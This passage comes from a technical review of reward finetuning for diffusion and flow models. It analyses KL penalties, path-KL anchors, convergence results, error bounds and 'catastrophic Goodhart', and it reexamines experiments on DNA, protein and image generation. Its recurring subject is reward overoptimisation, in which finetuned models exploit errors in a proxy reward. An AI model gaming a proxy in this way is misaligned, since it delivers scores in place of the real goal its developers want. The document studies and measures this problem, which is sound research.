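where v_line is the velocity of the straight line between the noise and the sample, v_old comes from a lagged copy of the model, and c sets the strength of the reward. The middle term pulls the model back towards the pretrained one.

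### Soft Q-functions and search

Kang and colleagues' SQDF (soft Q-based diffusion finetuning) uses the reward's gradient without differentiating through the sampling chain. A soft Q-function gives the best regularised reward attainable after a particular next step, which is the value function at the state that step produces. SQDF approximates it by predicting the clean image from the noisy state in one jump and scoring the prediction. The loss for each step is minus this score plus α times the step's KL divergence from the pretrained model, so the gradient passes through only one denoising step.

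The approximation replaces an exponential average over many possible images with the reward of one predicted image. In the Brownian example, the predicted output from x is x, so SQDF's control would be (3 − x)/α, which is the overshooting rule. The final samples would have mean 2.95 and variance 0.12. Two of Kang and colleagues' refinements reduce the problem. A consistency model, a network trained to jump from any noise level to a clean image, makes better predictions at high noise. A discount factor γ below 1 shrinks the reward signal at early steps, where the predictions are least reliable and each step has little influence on the result.

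In the example, the optimal control equals the overshooting rule multiplied by a factor that rises from 0.2 at the start to 1 at the end. The discount happens to rise in roughly the same way. With fifty steps, γ ≈ 0.97 also gives 0.2 at the start, and the outputs then have mean 2.59 and variance 0.16, closer to the targets of 2.4 and 0.20. However, the best γ depends on α and on the reward.

The loss applies to one state at a time, so the states can come from a replay buffer, a store of earlier samples. Kang and colleagues use the buffer to keep training on rare, high-reward and varied images that the current model might no longer produce.

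*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces DAV, which separates the search for good samples from the training by alternating between two steps. In the E-step, the sampler draws several candidates for each next state, guided by the reward's gradient if there is one, and selects among them using weights based on the same one-jump estimate of the soft Q-function. The M-step trains the model to make the resulting trajectories more probable. The search multiplies the number of network evaluations during training, but the finetuned model can sample with the usual number. DAV also works for discrete data such as DNA.

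The M-step minimises the divergence of the model from the search results, KL(found||model), which is large when the model omits something the search found. Lee and colleagues expect this direction to preserve more variety than the usual direction. But it can preserve only what the search has found, and each search starts from the current model. If both steps were exact and there were no discounting, one round would multiply the model's distribution by exp(r/α) and k rounds by exp(kr/α), so the effective weight would be α/k. In the four-output example with α = 1, the mean ground-truth reward would be 0.64 after one round, 0.75 after two and 0.12 after four.

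A variant, DAV-KL, adds λ times the divergence from the original pretrained model to the M-step. This stops the drift, though at a different distribution. If we treat sampling as a single step, DAV-KL settles where

log(p/p_data) = exp(r/α)/(λ E_p[exp(r/α)]) + constant

For the tilted distribution, the right-hand side is r/α plus a constant, but here it grows exponentially with the reward, so samples with the highest proxy scores gain disproportionately.

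### The path KL and the velocity anchor

ELEGANT, Adjoint Matching and DPOK penalise the path KL, an upper bound on the endpoint KL. A paper that reports the path KL as its "KL divergence" may therefore overstate how far the outputs have moved.

For flow models, most recent methods replace the path KL with a velocity anchor, the average of |v − v_pre|². Passaro and colleagues point out that an anchor with the right time weights equals the path KL when the sampling steps are Gaussian. We can find those weights from the relation that Domingo-Enrich and colleagues give between control and velocity. Substituting u = 2(v − v_pre) and σ² = 2(1 − t)/t into the path KL gives

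KL(P||Q) = E ∫ (t/(1 − t)) |v − v_pre|² dt

with noise at t = 0 and data at t = 1. A change in velocity therefore costs little near the noise and a great deal near the finished image. The same substitution with the noise level of Flow-GRPO gives weights of the same shape, 1.58 times as large. The memoryless schedule gives the smallest weight at every time, so any other noise level assigns a larger path KL to the same change in velocity.

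The methods that train on finished samples use simpler weights. The table shows some of the weights listed by Passaro and colleagues, converted to the direction of time used here and scaled to equal 1 at the midpoint. ORW-CFM-W2 and AdvantageFlow also train on finished samples.

| Time weight | t = 0.1 (near noise) | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 (near data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path KL, memoryless schedule | 0.11 | 1 | 9 |
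| Constant (ORW-CFM-W2) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RAM | 1.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| AdvantageFlow | 3.2 | 1 | 0.04 |

The path KL puts 81 times as much weight on a change at t = 0.9 as on the same change at t = 0.1, while RAM puts a ninth as much weight on the change at t = 0.9. Passaro and colleagues conclude that heuristic weights weaken the link between the anchor and the KL divergence. The practical effect may be smaller than the table suggests, because these methods apply the same time weight to the reward term. A network flexible enough to fit each value of t separately would then reach the same balance between reward and anchor whatever the weights. But a real network shares its parameters across times, so the weights determine which errors remain after training. Low weights near the data allow larger errors in fine detail, which the sampler adds last.

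The anchor departs from the theory in two other ways. Its gradient treats the samples as fixed, the same omission as in DPOK. The bound on the endpoint KL applies to outputs of the noisy sampler, but users often run flow models without noise, and the two samplers' outputs may differ if training was imperfect.

Some methods anchor the model to its own recent weights instead of the pretrained model. DiffusionNFT, as published, uses a lagged copy of the model being trained, although its official code adds a weak anchor to the pretrained model. AWM's main experiments use a moving average of the model's recent weights. Anchors to recent weights, like clipping in DDPO, limit how fast the model changes but not how far it can drift from the pretrained model.

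### Limits on drift without a target

Developers can also limit drift without a penalty by stopping training early, which can have much the same effect. If the network outputs only a constant push c, gradient ascent on the reward alone moves c from 0 towards 3 and passes through every penalised solution. With two coordinates, the two methods can give different results. If both rewards peak at 3 but the second is ten times flatter, −0.1(x − 3)²/2, the penalised pushes at α = 0.25 are 2.4 and 0.86. Plain gradient ascent that stops when the first push reaches 2.4 leaves the second at 0.45. An adaptive optimiser such as Adam would stop at a different point, so the result depends on the training procedure as well as on the reward and the pretrained model.

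Truncated backpropagation restricts which sampling steps training can change, but not how far the outputs can move. In the Brownian sampler without a reward, a push of 10 in the last fifth of the run moves the outputs as far as a constant push of 2 throughout. Uehara and colleagues tested two versions on DNA sequences, one that updated only the last fifth of the run and one that chose the cut-off at random, and neither prevented overoptimisation.

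Low-rank updates restrict the weights to a small family of changes, but a low-rank change can still be large. AlignProp's model collapsed to a single image even with these updates, so they are weak protection against collapse on their own.

Samples from a finetuned model may not follow the method's target distribution, even a well-defined one, if users apply classifier-free guidance after training, as many do. Guidance extrapolates from the model's output without the prompt towards its output with the prompt. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues finetune only the version with the prompt, and they note that the distribution of guided samples is generally unclear.

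### Convergence

None of this establishes that training reaches the optimum. The proof for Adjoint Matching shows that the optimal control is the only stationary point, assuming the network can represent any control, but it does not give a rate of convergence.

Han and colleagues prove a rate for a different algorithm, PI-FT (policy iteration for finetuning), in a paper that first appeared in December 2024. It works backwards from the last sampling step. With the value function V of the following step in hand, it repeats the update

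new correction ∝ (σ_t²/β_t) E[∇V(next state under the old correction)]

where the correction is the difference between the finetuned and pretrained scores, and β_t is the regularisation weight for that step. It then computes the value function for the current step and moves to the one before.

The repetition converges because the penalty limits how much a change in one correction affects the next. Let L bound how fast ∇V changes with the state. If two corrections move the next state to points a distance δ apart, the updated corrections move it to points at most (σ_t²L/β_t)δ apart. Han and colleagues require β_t to be large enough for this factor to be at most 1 − λ, with λ between 0 and 1. Each repetition then multiplies the error by at most 1 − λ, apart from errors inherited from later steps, which shrink in the same way. At λ = 0.5, ten repetitions reduce the error about a thousandfold.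 A larger λ gives faster convergence but needs a larger β_t, which keeps the model closer to the pretrained one.

The same condition guarantees that a unique optimum exists, even if the reward is not concave. For a single step with σ = 1 and reward x²/2, it requires β > 1, the same threshold above which Z is finite. This reward violates the theorem's assumption of a bounded slope, but the threshold is still correct. For the reward −x²/2, the condition also requires β > 1, although any positive weight would work, so it can be much stricter than necessary. The bound on L also grows at every step back towards the noise, so a long sampler may need a very large weight. The small weights developers use in practice are probably not covered by the guarantee.

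The other assumptions are also demanding. The reward and the pretrained score must both have bounded slopes that change at a bounded rate. Strictly speaking, the reward network in Uehara and colleagues' DNA experiment violates this assumption because it contains ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero. The theorem also requires each update to be exact, with no error from sampling or from a network's limited capacity. Han and colleagues assume a known reward and leave the unknown case to future work, so in practice the guarantee applies to the optimum for the proxy reward. They also keep the initial noise Gaussian, so the algorithm converges to the biased solution described in the previous section unless the sampler is close to memoryless.

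## When closeness to the pretrained model protects ground-truth reward

Uehara and colleagues offer the KL penalty as a protection against reward exploitation. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The proxy reward is accurate under p_data, because developers fit it to samples from p_data or from something similar.
2. The tilted distribution stays within the support of p_data.
3. Therefore the finetuned model's proxy reward is close to its ground-truth reward.

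The premise about support follows from the formula, since the tilt only multiplies the pretrained probabilities, but the premise about accuracy depends on the labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that language reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, regardless of model size.

The conclusion does not follow even when both premises hold. As the four-output example showed, an output can lie within the support and add almost nothing to the average error, yet still make up most of the finetuned model's samples.

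The proxy reward's accuracy does depend partly on support. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, paired responses that a language model produced during finetuning with the initial model's responses to the same prompts. They counted a response as unsupported if it contained a token that would not occur at that point under the distribution of the reward model's training data. The proxy agreed with a larger reference model about which response was better on 75.91 per cent of the supported pairs and 58.10 per cent of the unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50. Even so, it was wrong on about a quarter of the supported pairs.

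### A bound on the error

How large can the error become inside the support? The following calculation is our own. Let e(x) = r(x) − r*(x) be the proxy's error and ε² its mean square under p_data. Let w(x) = p(x)/p_data(x) be the factor by which finetuning changes the probability of x. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|E_p[e]| = |E_{p_data}[w e]| ≤ √E_{p_data}[w²] · √E_{p_data}[e²] = ε √(1 + χ²)

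where χ² = E_{p_data}[(w − 1)²] is the chi-squared divergence of p from p_data.

For the tilted distribution, w = exp(r/α)/Z. If the proxy reward has range R, meaning that its highest and lowest values differ by R, then w is never above exp(R/α). The average of w² under p_data equals the average of w under the tilted distribution, so it is at most exp(R/α) too. The gap between mean proxy reward and mean ground-truth reward is therefore at most

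ε exp(R/(2α))

With ε = 0.05 and R = 1, the bound is 0.08 at α = 1, 0.14 at α = 0.5 and 0.61 at α = 0.2. If the ground-truth reward also lies between 0 and 1, the bound is uninformative once α falls below about 0.17, because it then exceeds 1. The guarantee weakens so quickly that adding labels can hardly compensate. Halving α from 0.2 to 0.1 multiplies the bound by 12, so keeping it at 0.61 requires a mean squared error 148 times smaller. At the rate that Uehara and colleagues quote, the mean squared error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so this requires about 22,000 times as many labels.

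The bound is a worst case, but a simple example comes within a factor of two of it. Suppose the proxy reward is 1 for one output and 0 for all others. That output has a ground-truth reward of 0.39, and the pretrained model produces it 0.67 per cent of the time. The proxy is correct for every other output, so ε is 0.05. At α = 0.2, the tilted distribution produces the overrated output half the time, and the mean proxy reward is too high by 0.31. At α = 0.01, which Uehara and colleagues used in one of their DNA experiments, the bound is far too large to be useful. The finetuned model may still do well at that weight, but the support argument is no reason to expect it.

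The bound depends on χ² divergence, but the objective penalises KL divergence, which can be small even when χ² is large. For example, if finetuning raises an output's probability from one in a billion to 1 per cent, the KL divergence is only 0.15 nats, but χ² is about 100,000.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a related bound that starts from the correlation ρ between the proxy and ground-truth rewards under the original model:

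(gain in r*)/σ* ≥ (1/ρ) [(gain in r)/σ − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)]

Here σ and σ* are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the pretrained model. For a very light tilt, the gain in r, measured in standard deviations, is about √χ², so the right-hand side is positive for any positively correlated proxy. As the tilt gets stronger, χ² grows faster than the gain. If the proxy scores are Gaussian under the pretrained model and ρ = 0.9, improvement is guaranteed only up to a KL divergence of 1.4 nats. Raising ρ to 0.99 extends this limit only to 2.8 nats. For comparison, drawing a thousand samples and keeping the best one gives a KL divergence of 5.9 nats.

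### Errors with heavy tails

The bound for the tilted distribution assumes a reward with a limited range. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards without an upper limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The paper writes the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the ground-truth reward, which it calls utility, and X is the error.

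Whether closeness to the pretrained model protects ground-truth reward depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as a Gaussian, the probability of an error larger than t falls at least exponentially as t grows. In a heavy-tailed one, such as a power law, it falls more slowly than any exponential.

Their positive result concerns light tails. If V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the mean utility of the optimal model grows without limit as α approaches zero. (Strictly, the tails must be light enough to keep Z finite at every α, as Gaussian tails are.) The reason is that the tilting factor splits into two parts:

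exp((V + X)/α) = exp(V/α) · exp(X/α)

The utility V therefore has the same distribution as it would under a perfect proxy with the same α. The error X inflates the proxy reward and increases divergence from the pretrained model, but it does not reduce utility. If V and X are Gaussian with variances 1 and 0.25, mean utility rises to 1/α and mean proxy reward to 1.25/α, so 80 per cent of the gain in proxy reward is a gain in utility, whatever the value of α.

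Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice, and they show that weaker conditions are not enough. Let V be a standard Gaussian. Let X be Gaussian noise with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility. Yet the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from the noisy band, so mean utility stays bounded however hard one optimises. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1.)

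The negative result concerns heavy tails. Choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of all outputs with proxy rewards above t to c/t, where c is a constant. Apart from this, leave the relative probabilities unchanged. Each of the favoured outputs is worth more than t, so the mean proxy reward rises by at least about c. If F(t) is the pretrained model's probability of exceeding t, the KL divergence is roughly

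(c/t) log((c/t)/F(t))

With an exponential tail, log(1/F(t)) grows in proportion to t, and the divergence settles near c nats. With a heavy tail, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. The table shows this for F(t) = t⁻³ and c = 10.

| Threshold t | Pretrained probability above t | New probability above t | Gain in mean proxy reward | KL (nats) | log(1 + χ²) |
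|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 15 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 15 | 0.0003 | 18.4 |

In the second row, 99,999 of every 100,000 samples come from essentially the same distribution as before. Kwa and colleagues prove that if utility is light-tailed, its mean approaches the pretrained value as the KL divergence goes to zero. Increasing c can make the proxy reward arbitrarily high, so some models have a very high proxy reward, almost no divergence and no gain in utility. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

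With a heavy-tailed reward, the same slow decay makes Z = E[exp(r/α)] infinite for every weight α, so the objective J has no maximum. In the earlier example with the reward x²/2, by contrast, a large enough weight made Z finite. The objective does not steer training away from the catastrophic models, though training may still not find them. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on the training dynamics.

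Researchers tested whether real reward models have heavy tails by using the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly Gaussian. Results for 30,000 strings of random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with high scores, but the best one was so improbable that using it in 1 per cent of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean reward by less than 0.03. This is good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in this reward model, though a light-tailed reward does not strictly imply a light-tailed error, and the search covered only a small part of the possible strings.

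If the reward has a fixed maximum, Z is finite and the unlimited version of the problem cannot occur. Kwa and colleagues suggest bounding the reward where possible, but warn that clipping can introduce its own error when the true stakes are heavy-tailed, as in stock trading. A bounded proxy can still mislead, as the example with the 0.67 per cent output shows.

Another response is to replace KL with the Rényi divergence, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) do in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. This is a family of divergences that put more weight on large values of p/p_data as a parameter called the order increases. Order 1 is KL, and order 2 is log(1 + χ²), which rises in the last column of the table while KL falls. They prove that capping a Rényi divergence of order above 1 limits the gain in proxy reward even for a broad class of heavy-tailed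 rewards. At order 2, the optimum multiplies each pretrained probability by a factor proportional to r − t when the reward r exceeds a threshold t, and by zero otherwise. This factor grows much more slowly than an exponential.

In the experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model was trained to maximise the score of a small proxy reward model, and a stronger reward model stood in for the ground truth. Raising the proxy scores to the power 6, 8 or 10, while keeping their signs, gave them heavier tails without changing their order. Under the KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it generally rose and levelled off. But all runs used a penalty weight of 1, and the Rényi divergence never decreases as its order increases. The higher orders were therefore stronger penalties as well as differently shaped ones, and a heavier KL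 penalty might have prevented some of the collapse.

### Overoptimisation curves and the effect of the penalty

Gao and colleagues provided the standard measurements of how ground-truth reward changes during finetuning. Human ratings were too expensive for this purpose, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It labelled pairs of texts, and Gao and colleagues fitted proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to its labels. They then finetuned language models on the proxies and tracked both scores. With d = √KL, the gain in gold reward closely followed

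R(d) = d (a − b log d)

where a and b are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain is b·d. The whole gain is gone at d = exp(a/b), which corresponds to 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller b and so a later and higher peak.

Independent Gaussian error cannot explain this curve, because gold reward would then rise in proportion to proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward to dependence between error and utility, meaning that outputs the proxy overrates tend to be bad.

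Those runs had no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the weight of the penalty and found that the gold reward at a given KL divergence was the same with or without it. The penalty only made the gold reward level off earlier, which they compare to early stopping. It also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, widening its gap with the gold reward. This is consistent with theory, since the tilted distribution maximises proxy reward for a given divergence without any guarantee about gold reward.

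They warned that the result could be sensitive to training settings. In a forum post, *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, the first author, writing as leogao, was less confident in it than in the paper's other findings. A reader argued that the result must stop holding as the proxy improves, because with a perfect proxy, more proxy reward at the same divergence would mean more gold reward.

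Later experiments support parts of this account. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4-judged win rates as the gold measure, Gao and colleagues' curve also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic fit. Dai and colleagues found that KL-penalised training steadily improved gold reward only near the initial model.

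The penalty helps considerably compared with no protection. When Laidlaw and colleagues finetuned a language model on a small reward model and judged it with a larger one, the initial model scored 16.37. Training without regularisation reduced this to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best χ² penalty to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the spread of the KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose each penalty's weight by its ground-truth score, which a developer usually cannot see. The experiment does not settle the question about early stopping either, because the unregularised model had trained well past its peak.

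Results from 2026 are less favourable to KL penalties. *ARMOR* (2026) resumes reinforcement learning at the stage where overoptimisation sets in and measures divergence from the best model found so far. A very strong penalty held back all changes to the model, including useful ones, and *ARMOR* concludes that penalising KL in the usual direction is not enough to keep training both stable and improving. For diffusion models, *iADD* (2026) reports that a DPOK-style penalty reduced reward exploitation but performed worse than its own method without a penalty when the two were compared at equal reward or equal diversity.

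Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that several recent language models were trained without the KL penalty on tasks where a rule can check the answer. For learned rewards, Ackermann and colleagues instead penalise the squared length of the policy gradient. This steers training away from sharp peaks in the proxy, which are probably errors if the ground-truth reward changes smoothly. The gradient penalty worked better than a KL penalty in their experiments, including one in which a language model graded mathematics answers. However, their theory assumes a simple Gaussian policy, and the penalty does not protect against broad, flat errors. Lambert observes that many alternative regularisers disappear by the next generation of models, while the KL penalty has lasted.

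None of these results overturns the finding of Gao and colleagues, because none compares a penalised model with an unpenalised one stopped at the same divergence. There is strong evidence that a KL penalty prevents the worst exploitation, but only weak evidence that it gives more ground-truth reward than well-timed early stopping.

### Repairing the proxy

If the proxy is inaccurate on the samples the model generates during finetuning, developers can try to correct the proxy. One approach is to fit several reward models and lower the score when they disagree. Dai and colleagues tested this with four models, either subtracting a penalty for the variance of their scores or using the lowest score, but gold reward still deteriorated. Like the earlier check with two reward models, this approach misses errors that all the models share.

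A pessimistic proxy reward, one that never exceeds the ground-truth reward, in principle removes the need to stay close to the pretrained model. If r(x) ≤ r*(x) for every output x, then E_p[r*] ≥ E_p[r] for every distribution p, however far it is from p_data. Raising the expected proxy reward therefore raises a lower bound on the expected ground-truth reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF (2025)* trains a reward model with this aim. The language model performed much better with a KL penalty when the proxy was an ordinary one, but better without the penalty when the proxy was pessimistic. The guarantee depends on the proxy actually staying below the ground-truth reward, and a proxy that is far too low on good but unusual outputs will prevent the model from producing them.

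Dai and colleagues' method, BSPO (behaviour-supported policy optimisation), applies pessimism only outside the proxy's training data. It assigns the lowest possible value to any token that the data does not support and leaves other values unchanged. Gold reward kept rising with all three proxy sizes, even at divergences where KL-penalised models had begun to deteriorate. This suggests that closeness to the initial model is a poor guide to where the proxy is accurate, because the proxy can be accurate on some distant outputs and wrong on some nearby ones. BSPO does not correct the proxy's errors on supported responses, and the main experiments used a gold model in place of people. The method also needs next-token probabilities, which image diffusion models do not have.

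Collecting fresh labels is the most direct way to repair the premise about accuracy. If developers label samples from the current model and refit the proxy, the relevant χ² measures divergence from those samples rather than from p_data. Suppose proxy scores are Gaussian and finetuning moves their mean by three standard deviations. The factor √(1 + χ²) in the error bound is then 90. If the developers instead relabel and refit after each shift of one standard deviation, and achieve the same ε every time, the factor for the last stage is 1.65.

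Gao and colleagues use their fitted curve to estimate the benefit. If k rounds of labelling each cover a distance d/k and the constants stay the same, the final gold reward is

R(d) = d (a − b log d + b log k)

Four rounds would give 2.4 times the gain of a single round at the distance where the single round would peak. This is an extrapolation, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short. It also assumes that someone can keep measuring the ground-truth reward, which for proteins means making and testing a new batch in every round.

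## Experiments on ground-truth reward and diversity

Uehara and colleagues studied ground-truth reward using TFBind, a dataset of DNA sequences eight letters long. It gives each sequence's measured binding activity with a human transcription factor, a protein that regulates genes by attaching to DNA. The dataset covers nearly every sequence the model could produce, which makes true reward easier to study. They pretrained a diffusion model on the whole dataset but fitted the proxy reward to only half of it, so that the proxy would make mistakes. They finetuned the model using only the proxy, then compared the proxy's scores with the true binding activity of the generated sequences.

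### DNA sequences with known binding activity

ELEGANT and PPO + KL both used α = 0.01 in this test.

| Method | Mean proxy reward | Mean ground-truth reward | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No KL penalty | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| No penalty, random cut-off | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| No penalty, last fifth of the run only | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Guidance | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| PPO + KL | 0.987 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
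| ELEGANT | 0.989 | 0.88 | 0.11 |

Guidance here uses a classifier that recognises the top tenth of sequences.

The penalty improved ground-truth reward. ELEGANT's ground-truth reward was 0.12 higher than that of unpenalised training, while its proxy reward was 0.011 lower. Its ground-truth reward was also 0.04 higher than that of PPO + KL, at almost the same proxy reward. The reported uncertainty for these three methods is 0.02 or less, so variation between training runs is unlikely to explain these gains.

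Diversity fell by more than half even with the penalty. The mean Levenshtein distance between samples was 5.3 for the pretrained model, 2.5 for ELEGANT and 2.2 for PPO + KL. A distance of 2.5 is only slightly above the maximum possible in the earlier example with five fixed letters. Without the penalty the distance was 0.0, because the model produced the same sequence every time. The penalised models' diversity was measured at α = 0.005 and their ground-truth reward at α = 0.01, so no single penalised model has both measurements. Histograms for several weights show more varied samples and a slightly lower average reward as α rises, which agrees with the theory.

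The dataset has 65,792 entries, but only 4⁸ = 65,536 sequences of eight letters are possible. The surplus of 256 is exactly the number of sequences that read the same on both strands of DNA, so the dataset probably contains every possible sequence and lists those 256 twice. A model that reproduced this dataset would generate all sequences about equally often, and the penalty would have amounted to the entropy bonus that Uehara and colleagues had rejected as a general method. It could not have worked by keeping samples within the support of p_data, because no sequence would lie outside it.

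An entropy bonus can still reduce exploitation. The sequence with the highest proxy score is likely to be one that the proxy overrates, because choosing the maximum favours positive errors. A model that spreads its samples over many high-scoring sequences is less affected by the largest error. The size of this effect depends on which labels the proxy lacked, and Uehara and colleagues do not specify how they chose which half to leave out. If they left out the strongest binders, the proxy would probably be least accurate at the top of its range, where finetuning pushes the samples. Leaving out a random half would spread the errors more evenly.

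At α = 0.005, the reported path KLs were 82 for ELEGANT, 110 for PPO + KL and 709 for guidance. The printed formula lacks the factor of ½, so the true values may be half as large. If the pretrained model is roughly uniform over the 65,536 possible sequences, even a model that always produces the same sequence has an endpoint KL of only log 65,536, or 11.1 nats. Most of the reported divergence therefore does not appear in the frequencies of the finished sequences. A larger path KL also did not mean more exploitation, since guidance had the largest path KL and the smallest overestimate.

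The figures also suggest that training ended far from the optimum. If the divergence is 41 nats, the smaller reading, ELEGANT's regularised reward at α = 0.005 is 0.98 − 0.005 × 41, or about 0.78. A model that always produced one sequence with a proxy reward of 1 could score 1 − 0.005 × 11.1, or about 0.94. The tilted distribution must score at least as high, so by the earlier identity for the shortfall, ELEGANT's trajectories diverged from the optimal ones by at least 34 nats. The result is good evidence that ELEGANT's training procedure reduced exploitation on this task. It is weaker evidence about the tilted distribution, which the trained model did not reach. There are only 65,536 sequences, so one could compute the tilted distribution directly and look up its mean binding activity, but Uehara and colleagues do not report this.

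The test also lacks an important control, an unpenalised run stopped at the same proxy reward as ELEGANT. Unpenalised training ended at a proxy reward of 1.00 and ELEGANT at 0.989, so some of ELEGANT's advantage might come from stopping slightly short of the maximum rather than from the penalty itself.

### Fluorescent proteins

The second biological test used green fluorescent protein (GFP), which has 237 amino acids. Uehara and colleagues trained the diffusion model and the proxy on the top 33,637 of 56,086 variants with measured fluorescence. The penalised methods used α = 0.1.

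| Method | Mean proxy reward | Reported KL | Mean Levenshtein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.90 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Guidance | 0.94 | 624 | 2.1 |
| PPO + KL | 0.96 | 95 | 2.0 |
| ELEGANT | 0.98 | 32 | 2.2 |

ELEGANT did best on all three measures among the finetuned and guided models, but there was little room for improvement. The pretrained model already had a mean score of 0.90, and its proteins differed from one another by only 2.4 amino acids on average. The rewards are also proxy scores, as nobody made the new proteins to measure how brightly they glow. The experiment also has no run without a penalty, so it gives no evidence about whether the penalty prevented exploitation.

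The printed figures do not fit the stated objective either. At α = 0.1, a reward gain of 0.08 offsets the penalty for at most 0.8 nats of divergence, but ELEGANT's reported divergence was 32, or 16 with the missing factor. On these numbers, the pretrained model would have a higher regularised reward than any of the finetuned ones. One possible explanation is that training used rewards on a larger scale than the normalised scores in the table, in which case α = 0.1 cannot be compared directly with those scores.

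### Aesthetic scores for images

For images, Uehara and colleagues finetuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the LAION aesthetic predictor as the reward. This predictor is a small network that scores a picture using features from the image-recognition model CLIP. Training used 12,800 reward queries, with the names of 50 common animals as prompts. The evaluation prompts did not appear in training.

| Method | Weight α | Mean proxy reward | Reported KL |
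|---|---|---|---|
| No KL penalty | 0 | 8.80 ± 0.08 | 6.03 |
| Guidance | none | 6.41 ± 0.19 | 5.99 |
| PPO + KL | 0.001 | 5.98 ± 0.35 | 0.03 |
| ELEGANT | 1 | 8.62 ± 0.16 | 0.34 |

ELEGANT's aesthetic score was only 0.18 points lower than that of unpenalised training, with overlapping intervals, and its divergence was about 18 times smaller. In the sample pictures, Uehara and colleagues saw severe collapse in the unpenalised model by the tenth training epoch, when its score was only about 7, but they describe ELEGANT's animals as detailed and realistic.

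The experiment has no ground-truth reward or diversity score, so readers can judge only by eye whether the images were better or more varied. The comparison with PPO + KL is also weak. PPO + KL had a regularisation weight a thousand times smaller than ELEGANT's, yet its final divergence was a tenth of ELEGANT's. This probably reflects slow learning within the query budget rather than strong regularisation. In a separate plot, plain PPO reached a higher reward than PPO + KL but a lower one than ELEGANT.

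A divergence of 0.34 is also too small to be a total in nats. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.34 nats can change the probability of any event by at most 41 percentage points, so the finetuned distribution would overlap with the pretrained one by at least 59 per cent. The pretrained model averaged about 5.4 in later tests by other groups on similar prompts. Even if all the samples outside the overlap scored 10, the finetuned mean would be only about 7.5, well short of 8.62. The reported divergence must use another scale, perhaps an average over the coordinates of the image array. Comparisons within the table still make sense, but neither 0.34 nor the 18-fold ratio measures how far the distribution of images moved.

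In the appendix, Uehara and colleagues write that ELEGANT consistently produced higher-scoring images than the baseline at α = 10, and to a slightly lesser degree at α = 1. This conflicts with the theory, because at the exact optimum a smaller α can never lower the mean proxy reward. They also write that the unpenalised model scored below ELEGANT, although their table gives it the higher mean. Both comments concern a small set of sample pictures, so the choice of pictures could explain them. Incomplete training could also reverse the order of the two α values. The appendix doesn't give the mean score for α = 10 that would settle which value scored higher.

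### A preference score that training did not use

In the Adjoint Matching experiments, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues finetuned a text-to-image flow model on ImageReward and evaluated it with HPSv2, which was not used in training. Their diversity score compares images generated from the same prompt. Each result comes from three finetuning runs on different sets of 40,000 prompts, with 1,000 test prompts per run. The table compares the earlier results for λ with those of other methods, all using sampling without noise.

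| Method | HPSv2 | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| DRaFT-1 (last step only) | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| DRaFT-40 (all 40 steps) | 24.1 | 36.5 |
| ReFL | 23.1 | 32.7 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 1,000 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 2,500 | 24.1 | 39.9 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 12,500 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

At the largest λ, Adjoint Matching had almost the same HPSv2 score as DRaFT-1 and 10 more points of diversity. The standard errors on diversity are between 1 and 2 points, so this difference is well supported. DRaFT-40 had no penalty, yet its HPSv2 and diversity scores were within error of Adjoint Matching's at λ = 12,500. Adjoint Matching scored clearly higher than DRaFT-40 on ClipScore, which measures how well the image fits the prompt (31.7 against 30.1). All methods had roughly the same training time, so DRaFT-40 may simply have made less progress towards collapse.

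HPSv2 and diversity both changed by more than twice the combined standard error between the smallest and largest λ. Neighbouring values of λ are harder to tell apart. For example, raising λ from 2,500 to 12,500 changed each score by only about one standard error.

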